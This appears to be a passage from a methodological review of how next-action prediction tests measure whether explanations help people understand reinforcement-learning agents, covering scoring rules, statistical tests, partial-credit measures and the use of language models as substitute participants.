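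It also seems to help if people can quickly find the part of the explanation that applies. Labels in the policy graph and branches in the explanation of the driving policy made this easier. In the tank study, people with the most to look through took the longest and ran out of time most often. Being able to find the relevant part matters more than whether the explanation uses words or pictures, since words improved the policy graph but a diagram worked better than words for the driving agent.

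Explanations also fairly consistently help people more when they show where the agent's values come from than when they show only the values. Reward bars and the comparison of paths both separate the sources of reward, and both helped people notice what the agent was avoiding or ignoring. However, the evidence comes from two small games with simple rewards, and in MiniGrid the advantage over plain Q-values could be due to chance.

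The sizes of the effects are much harder to compare, and the scores should not be used to rank the methods because the tasks differed. The 70% score for CAPS required people to find a node as well as name an action, with the graph in view. RACCER's participants scored 76.2% when choosing among six actions from memory. The 85.7% score for the comparison of paths in MiniGrid required two correct answers to questions with two options each.

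Gains over a baseline can't be compared directly either, because the baselines differ. RACCER's gain of five percentage points is over another explanation, while the MiniGrid gain of 31 points is over no explanation. The gain over no explanation was 15 points in the causal StarCraft II experiments, but that test used longer clips and more complicated behaviour.

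## How should predictions be scored?

Most researchers score each prediction as right or wrong and report the accuracy, the share that were right. Gyevnar and Towers list accuracy as the basic measure for next-action prediction. One drawback, they say, is that the right answer may be easy to guess. An accuracy of 60% is unimpressive with two options but very good with 36.

### Correcting for chance

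A simple correction puts scores from tests with different numbers of options on the same scale:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

Correcting accuracy for chance gives random guessing a score of 0 on average and perfect prediction a score of 1. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.59 with 36.

Researchers can make this correction only if they know how many actions people could choose from. That number is unclear in the first StarCraft II experiment by Madumal and colleagues. People who read abstract causal explanations were 68% accurate, which becomes 0.36 after correction if there were two actions and 0.52 if there were three. Within one study, the correction can't change which group did best, because it rescales every group's score in the same way.

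The correction works best if people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, but they often don't. In the MountainCar test by McCalmon and colleagues, people without a policy graph shared a false belief about the car, so their 3% accuracy becomes a corrected score of about −0.45. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), many wrong answers also came from one shared mistake, confusing the agent being behind another car with it being in front.

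Participants in that study chose from four options, and the researchers used a one-sample z-test to check whether they did better than the 25% expected from guessing. The test divides the difference between the accuracy a and the chance level c by the typical error in n random guesses:

z = (a − c) ÷ √(c(1 − c)/n)

A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. If 30 people each answer four four-option questions and 40 of the 120 answers are right, z is about 2.1, so the group did significantly better than chance even though it got two-thirds of the answers wrong.

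### Measuring the gain

To find out whether the explanation helped, researchers take people's accuracy after seeing it and subtract either a control group's accuracy or the same people's accuracy beforehand. A gain of ten percentage points can mean different things depending on the starting accuracy. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the errors, while going from 90% to 100% removes all of them.

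Many researchers compare odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Zhang and colleagues had people predict an agent's action before and after an explanation, and found that the odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with their explanations as with none. Quadrupling the odds would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, or from 80% to about 94%.

They also compared their explanations with two weaker kinds, one written by a language model that saw examples of the agent's behaviour and the other a plain list of decision rules. The odds ratios were 14 and 18, much larger than the ratio against no explanation. This suggests that people predicted worse with the weaker explanations than with none. Someone who saw only the ratio of 18 might overestimate how much the new explanations helped, because much of the difference came from a poor alternative.

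When the same people answer under two conditions, McNemar's test works well for comparing right and wrong answers. It uses only the people whose result changed. Suppose 29 people answer one question twice, and ten change from wrong to right while two change from right to wrong. If the explanation had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time.

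Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare their explanations with ones written by a human expert. They found no significant difference and concluded that the two were on a par. But with only 29 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. To show that two explanations are equally good, researchers need to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

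### What should "I don't know" earn?

Madumal and colleagues give two points for a right answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. Subtracting one point from each of these scores changes them to 1, 0 and −1 but keeps the participants in the same order.

Medical schools in several countries use rules of this kind, known as formula scoring, in tests that students take repeatedly during their training. Students lose points for a wrong answer but can choose a question mark without penalty. Blind guessing among k options earns zero points on average only if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1/(k − 1) points. This is 1 point with two options, half a point with three and 1/35 of a point with 36. Under the StarCraft II rule, blind guessing therefore averages zero only if there are two actions. With three, a blind guess loses a third of a point on average.

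Even a neutral penalty doesn't affect everyone equally. According to *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, students who dislike risk tend to choose the question mark even when they have partial knowledge. *The progress test of medicine* describes a check on this in the Netherlands, in which students who did not know an answer also marked the option they thought most likely. Formula scoring gave a lower percentage of correct answers, which suggests that it had missed some of what the students knew.

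The alternative is to count only correct answers and expect people to answer everything. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* gives two arguments for this: the score includes partial knowledge and doesn't depend on a student's willingness to guess. However, luck affects the scores more. *The don't know option in progress testing* describes the decision as a choice between bias and random error, and finds that a "don't know" option makes the test a less valid measure of knowledge. It also suggests the option may be worthwhile if the aim is partly to teach students to recognise what they don't know.

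Bias is usually a worse problem than random error when comparing explanations. An explanation may make people more confident without teaching them anything, which changes their scores because they choose "I don't know" less often. Random error affects all groups alike, and researchers can reduce it by asking more questions. They can still learn how sure people are by requiring an answer and asking for a separate confidence rating, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend.

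### Should speed count?

A clear explanation should let people answer quickly, and a computer can easily record how long they take. Gyevnar and Towers suggest using response times alongside accuracy as a rough measure of mental effort, but call them "very noisy". A slow answer may come from someone who is confused, careful or interrupted.

Koujalgi and colleagues left speed out of their scores because they wanted participants to think analytically. They also argue that scoring speed would penalise people who like to gather all the information before deciding. There is also no obvious way to weigh seconds against correct answers, and if researchers combine the two, a group could score higher by guessing quickly. It is safer to report times separately and check whether correct answers took more or less time than wrong ones.

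### Answers that are not independent

The z-test above treats the 120 answers as independent, which overstates the evidence, as it did in the StarCraft II follow-up. Statisticians measure how alike one person's answers are with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different people and 1 if they are always the same. If each person gives m answers, n answers are worth about

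n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four answers each and a ρ of 0.2, the 120 answers are worth only 75. The z of 2.1 falls to about 1.7, which is no longer significant.

Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating one total per person and comparing the totals with an analysis of variance, as Madumal and colleagues did in their first StarCraft II experiment. The totals still hide a second kind of dependence, because all participants usually answer the same questions and a hard question lowers everyone's score. An explanation may also suit the eight states in the test but not the thousands of others the agent visits.

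*Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of human reasoning, explains that classical methods such as analysis of variance can generalise from a sample to a wider population in only one respect, usually from the participants to other people. To generalise to other questions as well, researchers need to treat the questions as a sample too. A mixed model does both. For next-action prediction, it could look like this:

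log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁·explanation + β₂·practice + uᵢ + wⱼ

P is the probability that person i answers question j correctly, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. "Explanation" is 1 for people who received one and 0 for the control group, so β₁ is the effect of the explanation. "Practice" is the number of questions the person has already answered. The term uᵢ represents the person's ability and wⱼ represents how easy the question is. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely they vary. Statisticians call these crossed random effects, because each person answers many questions and many people answer each question.

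Using log odds also prevents impossible results. In an example from *Mirror symmetry and aging*, an analysis of variance on percentages could give an average of 90% an interval from 65% to 115%. A mixed model of individual answers that uses log odds can't predict more than 100%. According to *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, such a model also keeps information that researchers lose when they average each person's answers.

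*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a model, although the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. In the main experiment, 693 people made 7,455 judgements about 678 texts with the help of one of four kinds of explanation. People were right 65.6% of the time with the best kind. After adjusting for practice and for differences between people and between texts, the model's estimate was 63.7% (95% interval 60.4% to 66.8%), compared with 55.1% for the next best kind.

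A pilot study suggested that some explanations nudged people towards answering "human", so the researchers added a term that let each explanation's effect differ between human and AI texts. Prediction studies may need a similar term. If an explanation simply makes people say "attack" more often, it will seem to improve predictions in states where the agent attacks and worsen them elsewhere.

The formula above assumes that the explanation changes the odds by the same factor for every question. That is doubtful for an experiment like the tank study by Anderson and colleagues, where reward bars seemed to help at some decisions and not at others. Researchers can let the effect vary between questions by adding a random slope. But four or eight questions are too few to estimate that variation well, and recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem, because they would all be answering questions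 about the same few states.

### Floors and ceilings

If almost everyone gets a question right, or almost everyone gets it wrong, no analysis can use it to separate the groups. Koujalgi and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring creates many such questions when an agent has a lot of actions. Only one answer counts as correct, so a person who picks the agent's second choice gets the same score as one who picks its last. Researchers may then miss a real difference between explanations (a type 2 error).

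Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit according to how the agent itself rated the predicted action. They define four measures.

**Loss in value.** Let â be the action the agent took, a the action the participant predicted and V the value the agent gives to an action. Then:

LV = V(â) − V(a)

For an agent that learns Q-values, V(a) is the Q-value of a in that state. A correct prediction has a loss of zero, and so does a wrong prediction if the agent rated the predicted action as highly as the one it took.

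**Loss in rank.** Let R(a) be the position of action a when the agent's values are in order, with 1 for the best. Then:

LR = R(a) − R(â)

Koujalgi and colleagues print the two terms in the reverse order, which would make the losses negative if 1 is the best rank. The order above matches their reported results, which are positive.

The first decision in the tank study shows how the two measures differ. The agent's Q-values for attacking the four quadrants were 31, −28, −284 and −313, and it attacked the quadrant worth 31.

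| Predicted action | Q-value | Right or wrong | Loss in value | Loss in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's first choice | 31 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Second choice | −28 | Wrong | 59 | 1 |
| Third choice | −284 | Wrong | 315 | 2 |
| Fourth choice | −313 | Wrong | 344 | 3 |

The three errors are evenly spaced in rank, but in value the second choice is fairly close to the best action, while the other two are far worse and about equally bad. Loss in value therefore better reflects which actions the agent considered close. But it depends on the units of the reward, so an error of 59 points in this game can't be compared with an error in another game. Ranks are easier to compare, but only between decisions with similar numbers of actions.

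**Discretised loss in rank** turns ranks into a few grades. With 36 squares to choose from, Koujalgi and colleagues gave an A for predicting any of the agent's top four, a B for ranks 5 to 8, a C for 9 to 12, a D for 13 to 16 and an F for anything worse. The grades are easy to plot and read, but predicting the agent's fourth choice earns the same grade as predicting its actual move. Someone choosing squares at random would get an A about one time in nine.

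**Modified rank-biased overlap.** This compares two rankings. One is the agent's own, and the other comes from a group of participants, with the action that most people predicted at the top. Actions that nobody predicted are left out. For each depth d, the program counts how many actions appear in the top d of both lists and divides the count by d, or by the length of the participants' list if that is shorter. Call the result A(d). If the agent ranks k actions, the score is:

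mRBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + … + pᵏ⁻¹·A(k)] + pᵏ·A(k)

The number p is between 0 and 1, and a lower p gives the top of the list more weight. Koujalgi and colleagues don't state which value of p they used, but 0.9 reproduces several of their published scores.

Suppose 18 of 31 people predict the tank's second choice, 12 predict its first and one predicts its third. The two lists have different top actions, so A(1) is 0. Their top two places contain the same actions, so A(2) is 1, as are A(3) and A(4). With p at 0.9, the score is 0.9.

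Koujalgi and colleagues modified an existing measure because, in their study, it gave a group that was unanimously right about a move a lower score (0.57) than a group in which some people were wrong (0.65). The original measure kept dividing by larger and larger numbers after the short list of votes had run out. The modified measure gives the two groups 1 and 0.955, respectively.

The modified version uses the ranking of actions by votes but not the number of votes each received, so a group in which all 31 people predict the second choice also scores 0.9, although nobody was right. If everyone predicts the worst of four actions, the group still scores 0.73. Each group also gets only one score per question, so there is no variation between people to use in an ordinary significance test. Koujalgi and colleagues note that researchers could get a score for each person by asking participants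 to rank several actions.

### The study on a 36-square board

To try out the measures, Koujalgi and colleagues recruited 86 people at Oregon State University, none of them computer science students. The game was noughts and crosses on a board of nine columns and four rows, with four in a row needed to win. For each square, a neural network estimated the agent's chances of winning, losing and drawing, and the square's value was the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The paper sometimes gives the number of possible actions as 144, apparently because it multiplies the 36 squares by the four in a row needed to win.

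The researchers tested three displays of these scores. The first plotted the scores of all squares over time. The second put a small chart of past scores in each square of the board. The third sorted the scores from best to worst at each of the agent's decisions. Each of the eight groups received none, one, two or all three of the displays.

Participants watched the agent play three games, then predicted four of its moves in another game. They could look back at earlier moves and their displays, but saw nothing about the next move until they had answered.

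| Prediction | Agent's move | Correct out of 86 | What people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F2 | 10 (12%) | Many different squares |
| 2 | D2 | 3 (3%) | 62% chose G3 |
| 3 | G2 | 3 (3%) | 44% chose E2 |
| 4 | E2 | 80 (93%) | Nearly everyone chose E2, a winning move |

Random guessing among 36 squares would produce two or three correct answers per question, so the first three predictions were close to chance. Nearly everyone predicted the fourth move correctly. Elsewhere the paper gives the share as 89.5%, or 77 people, which would still be nearly everyone. With right-or-wrong scoring, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

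Counting only exact answers as correct hides how well people did on the second prediction. Only three people were right, about as many as would be right by guessing, but 53 chose G3, one of the agent's top four squares, so they clearly weren't guessing. The grading system gives all 53 an A, which moves scores on the question from near the minimum to near the maximum. The same happened with the third prediction. Partial credit was fairer on both questions but still left little room to compare the groups.

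Only the first prediction produced a good spread of scores. The table shows each group's average. A person choosing at random would lose about 17 ranks on average.

| Displays | Loss in value | Loss in rank | Modified rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 10.6 | 0.465 |
| Over time | 0.047 | 5.1 | 0.527 |
| On the board | 0.066 | 7.2 | 0.480 |
| Best to worst | 0.064 | 7.1 | 0.573 |
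| Over time and on the board | 0.084 | 9.6 | 0.477 |
| Over time and best to worst | 0.058 | 6.5 | 0.706 |
| On the board and best to worst | 0.136 | 15.4 | 0.297 |
| All three | 0.065 | 6.8 | 0.581 |

The group that saw scores on the board and sorted from best to worst did hardly better than chance. Loss in rank differed significantly among the eight groups (ANOVA, F(7,78) = 2.2084, p = 0.0423), but not after Koujalgi and colleagues removed the near-chance group (p = 0.681). They concluded that this group was responsible for the difference.

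This is the only significant result that partial credit produced, and it is not significant after correction for the number of tests. If researchers run four independent tests at the 5% level, one for each prediction, they have about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The result would miss the threshold of 0.0125 for four tests, and even the threshold of 0.025 for two. Koujalgi and colleagues mention no such correction. They had a good reason to focus on the first prediction, since the others had floor or ceiling effects, but they could only know that after seeing the answers.

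Removing the worst group is also weak evidence that this combination of displays does harm, because taking out the most extreme of eight groups usually makes the rest look more alike, even if that group was extreme by chance. Judging by the figures for the two tests, the group had only 13 members. Too much information isn't an obvious explanation for its poor results either, because people who saw all three displays did much better.

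The first and second predictions also show how value and rank can score the same error differently. At the first, the agent valued its best square at 0.2118 and its second best at 0.2009. At the second, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Predicting the second-best square is an error of one rank both times, but the loss in value is 0.0109 at the first prediction and 0.0427 at the second. The first was a much closer decision for the agent, so an error there is less serious.

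### Rescoring the tank study

Koujalgi and colleagues also applied their measures to the answers of the 124 people in the tank study. They added up each person's losses over the 14 decisions and found no significant difference between the four groups, whether losses were measured by rank (p = 0.59) or by value (p = 0.87). In a regression that also included features of the game map, the automatic selection procedure dropped the type of explanation first, as the least useful predictor.

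Modified rank-biased overlap produced many ties. By the researchers' count, the group with both displays had the best or joint best score at ten decisions, compared with eight for the control group. Some scores for this game are as low as 0.55, below the 0.73 minimum that the formula gives for a complete ranking of four actions with p = 0.9. This could happen if the agent's list left out an action that some people had chosen, so these scores should be interpreted with caution.

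The summed losses may have hidden real differences. In the original results, the control group did best at some decisions and people with reward bars did best at others, and these differences can cancel out in a total. A few high-stakes decisions can also dominate the total. One wrong answer at the first decision can lose 344 points, while an error at a decision with similar Q-values loses very little. Researchers could reduce this imbalance by dividing each loss by the largest possible loss at that decision. The three errors in the earlier table would then score 0.17, 0.92 and 1.

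*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) later looked at each decision separately, comparing two versions of the explanations for a similar board game in a study with 69 people and 17 predictions. It scored predictions by the absolute size of the loss in value, so predicting a better-rated action than the one the agent took also counted as an error. Differences between the versions were visible at six moves with this scoring, compared with one under right-or-wrong scoring.

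The researchers then read participants' comments to find out why. The revised version included a list of the agent's top five options for its previous move. At three of the six moves, the game was still going the same way, and the old list was a good guide to the next move. At the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who had the list chose an outdated option significantly more often than people who didn't. Partial credit had helped the team find a fixable fault in the explanation. But "visible" differences are weaker evidence than significant ones, and anyone who inspects 17 pairs of plots is likely to see a few differences due to chance.

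### What partial credit needs and what it can't repair

Researchers can give a prediction partial credit only if the agent rates actions it doesn't take. Koujalgi and colleagues note that if an agent outputs only its chosen action, researchers can score predictions only as right or wrong. If it can rate any action they ask about, they can calculate loss in value from its ratings of the action it took and the action the participant predicted. Loss in rank requires ratings for every action. That is easy with 36 squares but infeasible in the full version of StarCraft II, where one agent had about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore suggest loss in value or a partial ranking for very large or continuous action spaces, though they tested only spaces of 36 and four actions.

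If an agent doesn't rate its actions, researchers can group similar actions and accept any prediction in the right group, but they must decide what "similar" means. In basketball, for example, a short jump shot looks like a three-point shot but earns the same two points as a dunk. Researchers don't have to make this decision if the agent provides ratings, though these measure only expected reward. Two actions can have nearly the same Q-value for opposite reasons, such as attacking for a large but risky reward and retreating for a small but safe one. A participant who confuses them would lose almost no points despite misunderstanding the agent's plan.

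Koujalgi and colleagues also distinguish between artificial floors and ceilings, which come from giving no credit for near misses, and real ones, which come from people giving the same answer. Partial credit can remove the artificial ones, but it can't make the fourth prediction on the board more informative, because almost everyone saw the winning move. Only a different question would do that, which is a good reason to test questions on a few people before the main study.

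Partial credit can also reward people for knowing the game. A competent agent gives high values to good moves, so a participant who ignores the explanation and picks a sensible move will often score well. The 53 people who predicted G3 may have learned how the agent weighs its options or just seen a chance to get three in a row.

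## Does a correct prediction show that the explanation was understood?

A correct prediction does not on its own show that the explanation was understood. Someone who correctly predicts that the soldier in the grid world will go north may have understood the explanation. They may instead have guessed, said what they would do themselves, noticed that the soldier usually goes north, or read the word "north" in the explanation. All of these get the same score. A person can also understand an agent well and still predict its next action wrongly.

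### Right answers without understanding

Some correct predictions are lucky guesses. Suppose people know the answer to 40% of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. They will be right 55% of the time, and more than a quarter of their correct answers will be guesses. Correcting for chance recovers the 40% for the group, but it can't show which answers people knew. Researchers need a reason or a confidence rating with each prediction to tell which those were.

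Common sense is harder to correct for, because people who rely on it don't choose at random. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) measured how far people's own preferences influence their predictions of an AI system. Participants first made economic choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing it and playing strategic games. They then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose for a human user in the same problems, and earned a bonus for coming close to its average choice. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual predictions were also highly correlated with participants' own choices, and the study found no evidence that people with more experience of such systems predicted better.

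He and colleagues describe a person's prediction with a simple formula:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

ρ measures how much people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how much of the AI's departure from typical human behaviour they anticipate. Someone with accurate beliefs has a ρ of 0 and an r of 1. In an invented example, people invest $50 in a risky asset on average, and the AI invests $80. A cautious person who would invest $20, with a ρ of 0.5 and an r of 0.2, adds half of their own $20, half of the average $50 and a fifth of the $30 gap between the AI and the average. Their prediction is $41, which is $39 too low. If the AI had invested $40 instead, the same person would have predicted $33, an error of $7, and would have looked much better informed without knowing any more about the AI.

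The experiment concerned one language model and economic choices, so the effect may be larger or smaller for game-playing agents. Researchers can check for it by asking participants what they would do in each state before asking what the agent will do. The most informative states are those where a participant's own choice differs from the agent's action, because an explanation that has taught people about the agent should improve their predictions there.

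A predictor can also get the action right but give the wrong reason for it. Zhang and colleagues could check this because they had scripted their rescue agents and knew what each one was trying to do. They had GPT-4 explain an agent's move without information about its policy, then predict the next move. In one set of 20 cases, the agent's rule was to explore every room first, and it was heading for something more than a step away. GPT-4 predicted the right action in 13 cases but gave a correct reason in only 5, so at least 8 of its 13 correct predictions came with a wrong reason. Asking for reasons is a good safeguard, but it is harder to apply to a trained agent, which has no script to check the reasons against.

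People also learn from watching the agent. In the MiniGrid experiment by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, the group without explanations did much better than chance, so a control group needs to watch the agent for as long as the groups that get explanations.

The crudest way to extrapolate is to expect the same thing again. Hong and Roth checked whether language models did this when predicting another model's answers. They counted how often the prediction repeated the other model's answer to the previous question, and looked separately at cases where that answer was wrong. Researchers could do the same in a game by counting how often people predict the action the agent has just taken. The test would need enough states where the agent switches to a different action.

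Finally, an explanation may teach people about the task but little about the agent. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how three others would answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. When the predictor was given the step-by-step reasoning of one of them, a Llama model, it predicted Llama's exact answers 24.0 percentage points more often. The same reasoning also improved its predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help predict any model's answers.

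The StarCraft II explanations by Madumal and colleagues may improve predictions by teaching people about the game in general, since they describe how the game works and assume that the agent plays sensibly. To test this, researchers could give another group explanations of a different agent playing the same game. If that group predicts the original agent's actions just as well, people have learned about the game and not about the particular agent.

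### When the explanation contains the answer

A reader can predict an action most reliably when the explanation states it. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to explain decisions in several settings, including small battles in StarCraft II. The model was given the events leading up to a decision but not the decision itself. Its reward for each sentence depended on how much that sentence raised the estimated probability of the true decision. GPT-4o then read the explanations and tried to infer what the agent had done.

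GPT-4o predicted the agent's action correctly 76.4% of the time in the StarCraft II battles. When the researchers masked every explicit mention of the decision, its accuracy fell only to 74.3%. Yang and colleagues found that the decision usually still followed from the reasoning. They wanted this from an explanation, but it means that masking does little to stop readers from predicting the action without understanding the policy. For example, a reader told that the nearest enemy is almost dead and within range can infer that the agent will attack it, but may still have no idea when the agent would retreat.

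A stronger safeguard is the learn-then-predict design that Gajcin and Dusparic used for RACCER, because participants can't look up the answer.

Gyevnar and Towers note that a next-action test rules out explanations that include the next action, even though the next action is a helpful or necessary part of some explanations. In their teamwork example, the soldier tells a human player, who controls the villager, that it is about to cross the bridge because a skeleton is approaching from the south. The player can then move closer to the soldier and keep farming safely. In a prediction test, the same message would give away the answer.

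Banning explanations that reveal the action would therefore exclude messages that a teammate would want. But if researchers allow them, a method that announces the action and gives no reason can get a perfect score. Asking about a different state avoids this problem but changes what the test measures. The message about the bridge might teach the player nothing about the soldier's behaviour elsewhere, and it would then score badly even though it served its purpose.

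Correct predictions also don't show that people noticed what was wrong with an explanation. Zhang and colleagues asked their 29 participants to mark any false statements or faulty logic. False statements did not significantly reduce the accuracy of people's predictions, and there was no significant relationship between the explanations people marked and those that contained errors. The researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors, but their data are too imprecise to show this. The odds ratio was 1.6, with a 95% interval, calculated from the reported standard error, of about 0.3 to 10. People may have been quite good at spotting errors, or they may have been less likely to mark an explanation when it contained one.

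### Wrong answers from people who understand

When two actions are nearly equal in value, a small error in estimating those values can lead to a wrong prediction. In the MiniGrid example, the average Q-values are 9.84 and 9.66, so someone who understood what the agent was avoiding but overestimated the value of the worse path by 2% would predict the wrong direction.

Partial credit reduces the penalty for such errors. Researchers can also avoid the problem through their choice of questions. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) used only grid-world states with a single best action. Also excluding states where the top actions are nearly tied would require a cut-off, and a strict one could remove many of the decisions that people find puzzling.

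A random policy causes a different problem, because even someone who knows it completely can't be sure of the next action. Suppose that in a certain state the soldier goes north 60% of the time, attacks 30% of the time and goes east 10% of the time. An observer who knows these probabilities exactly does best by always predicting "north", and is right 60% of the time on average. On ten questions like this, the observer has a 37% chance of getting five or fewer right.

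An observer with the same knowledge could do even worse by predicting each action at random, as often as the soldier takes it. They would be right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. That isn't far above the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three actions, even though they know everything there is to know about the soldier's choice.

More participants won't solve the problem if they all watch the same recording. The soldier's random choices are then identical for everyone, so all the observers who always predict "north" make the same mistakes. Researchers can count the most likely action as correct, whatever happened in the recording. If they prefer to score against what happened, they can work out the best accuracy that anyone could expect:

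ceiling = average, over the test states, of the highest π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The ceiling can replace 100% in the correction for chance:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance level) ÷ (ceiling − chance level)

With three options and a highest achievable accuracy of 60%, an accuracy of 50% gives a corrected score of 0.63. The ordinary correction for guessing would give 0.25, making a fairly good understanding of the agent look poor.

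*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* describes a program trained to predict whether someone would judge a text to be written by a person or an AI. The program had information about the text and the accompanying explanation, but not about the person judging it. Because people disagreed about the same material, even a program that always predicted the majority's answer would be right only 72.9% of the time. The trained program was right 71.0% of the time, which is 92% of the possible improvement over the 50% expected from random guessing.

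Someone may also fully understand one decision but lack the information to predict the next. Zhang and colleagues found this in cases where a rescue agent was one step away from its immediate goal, such as clearing a pile of rubble. Their explanations listed the rules behind the current action. With these rules, GPT-4 correctly explained all 20 decisions by agents that put rescue first, but it predicted the following action only 40% of the time. The low score reflects missing information rather than misunderstanding, because the agent's next move after clearing the rubble depended on rules that the explanation had left out.

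### Modelling how people learn from examples

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers replace them with a program that makes the predictions. The program has to learn from explanations in roughly the way people do, and Lage and colleagues show how much depends on this. They studied summaries of a policy, which consist of a few states and the action the agent takes in each. They compared two ways in which a person might get from these examples to a prediction in a new state:

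- Imitation learning: find similar states in the summary and predict the action the agent took there. This requires no idea of what the agent wants.
- Inverse reinforcement learning: infer from the examples which rewards the agent is pursuing, then work out what an agent with those rewards would do.

The researchers wrote a program for each approach and a method for choosing the examples that would best teach it. For the experiment with people, they selected summaries and questions that clearly distinguished the two approaches. The programs answered those questions correctly 67% to 100% of the time with examples chosen for their own approach, but only 11% to 33% of the time with examples chosen for the other.

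They then gave the summaries to 147 people. Some questions were about a simulated HIV patient. Participants saw bar charts of six blood measurements and predicted which of two drugs, if any, the agent would prescribe. The researchers disguised the disease and the drugs so that medical knowledge would not help. The other questions were about an agent moving over a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour gave a different reward. After three practice questions, each person made nine predictions with the summary in view and described how they had made them.

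| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25% | 20% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for inferring rewards | 33% | 37% |
| People who described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| People who described inferring rewards | One person | 27% |

In the HIV task, most people looked for a similar chart and copied the treatment. They did significantly better when the examples were chosen to suit that approach. Their correct answers show that they could match charts, but not that they knew what the agent was trying to achieve.

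On the grid, the choice of examples made no significant difference to accuracy, but people's approach did. The 20 people who described working out the agent's aim were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. Those who worked out the aim may also have been more careful in general, so their approach may not explain the whole gap. Most of the other descriptions were too vague to classify.

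These results make it risky to rely on a single program to stand in for human participants. In the HIV task, the program that infers rewards scored 78% with the examples that people found less helpful, so relying on it would have meant choosing the wrong summary. Real participants also used information that neither program had. Some thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had said it responded only to colours.

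### Language models as participants

A language model is an attractive substitute for a person because it can read the same instructions and explanations, but it also has a great deal of prior knowledge. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested whether language models use explanations at all when they predict another program's outputs.

Four language models predicted the output of text classifiers, which sorted biographies by profession, film reviews by opinion and other short texts by topic or emotion. In a typical run, the model was given 20 texts with the classifier's labels and some form of explanation, then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts without explanations. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier had labelled half of them wrongly. A language model that always gave the true label would therefore score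 about 50%.

In the simplest condition, the language models received a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no examples or explanations. They still scored above 70% on several sets of texts. To reach 70%, a model that matches all the classifier's correct labels must also reproduce 40% of its mistakes. The models could do this without having seen any of the classifier's labels, perhaps because the same texts are ambiguous for both.

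Adding explanations improved the scores of three of the four models, but only slightly. The content of the explanations often made little difference. For the label "dentist", one method's main entry was a list of academic words, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", that counted against the label. Another method's entry included "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in favour. Both methods led to the same average score of 71.2% on the set of biographies that included dentists. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

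Telling the models to reproduce the classifier's answers, even where they disagreed, didn't solve the problem and generally lowered their scores. The researchers also replaced the class names with codes such as "Class_0" so that the models could not classify the texts themselves, but this created another shortcut. An "explanation" that only gave the class each code stood for scored higher than every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline in any test with coded names, along with many cases where the classifier is wrong.

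They present the shortcut as a hypothesis that fits their results, and they don't claim that the models ignored the explanations entirely. They tested only language models with at most 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, and larger models may make better use of explanations. The models predicted the outputs of text classifiers, and none of the experiments involved a game-playing agent.

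Some evidence comes from reinforcement learning, though much of it is old. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models did worse on harder tasks, such as moving objects with a robot arm, than on MountainCar. A longer record of the agent's behaviour usually helped up to a point, but beyond that it could reduce accuracy. All three models are now far behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

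In the study's manual check, the researchers showed each model a possible next action in MountainCar and had it judge whether the action was right. They scored 50 judgements twice, once against what the agent did and once by a human reviewer's opinion. GPT-3.5 was right 67% of the time by the first standard and 60% by the second. The smaller Llama model scored 52% and 40%. The two standards differ because the agent sometimes acted illogically, so a judgement can match the agent's action but seem wrong to a careful reader, or be sensible but count as an error.

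The rescue experiments by Zhang and colleagues are closer to the problem that Poché and colleagues describe, because GPT-4 expected agents to put rescue first. In 20 cases, the agent was exploring, its move fitted either exploration or rescue, and GPT-4 had no information about its policy. GPT-4 did not identify the strategy correctly in any of these cases.

In the same study, the explanations that helped GPT-4 most with the exploring agents also helped people more than the two weaker kinds did. This match between the model's results and those of a small group of people gives researchers some grounds for using the model to test many more states. But one match, in one simulated rescue mission, is not enough to show that a language model can replace human participants elsewhere.

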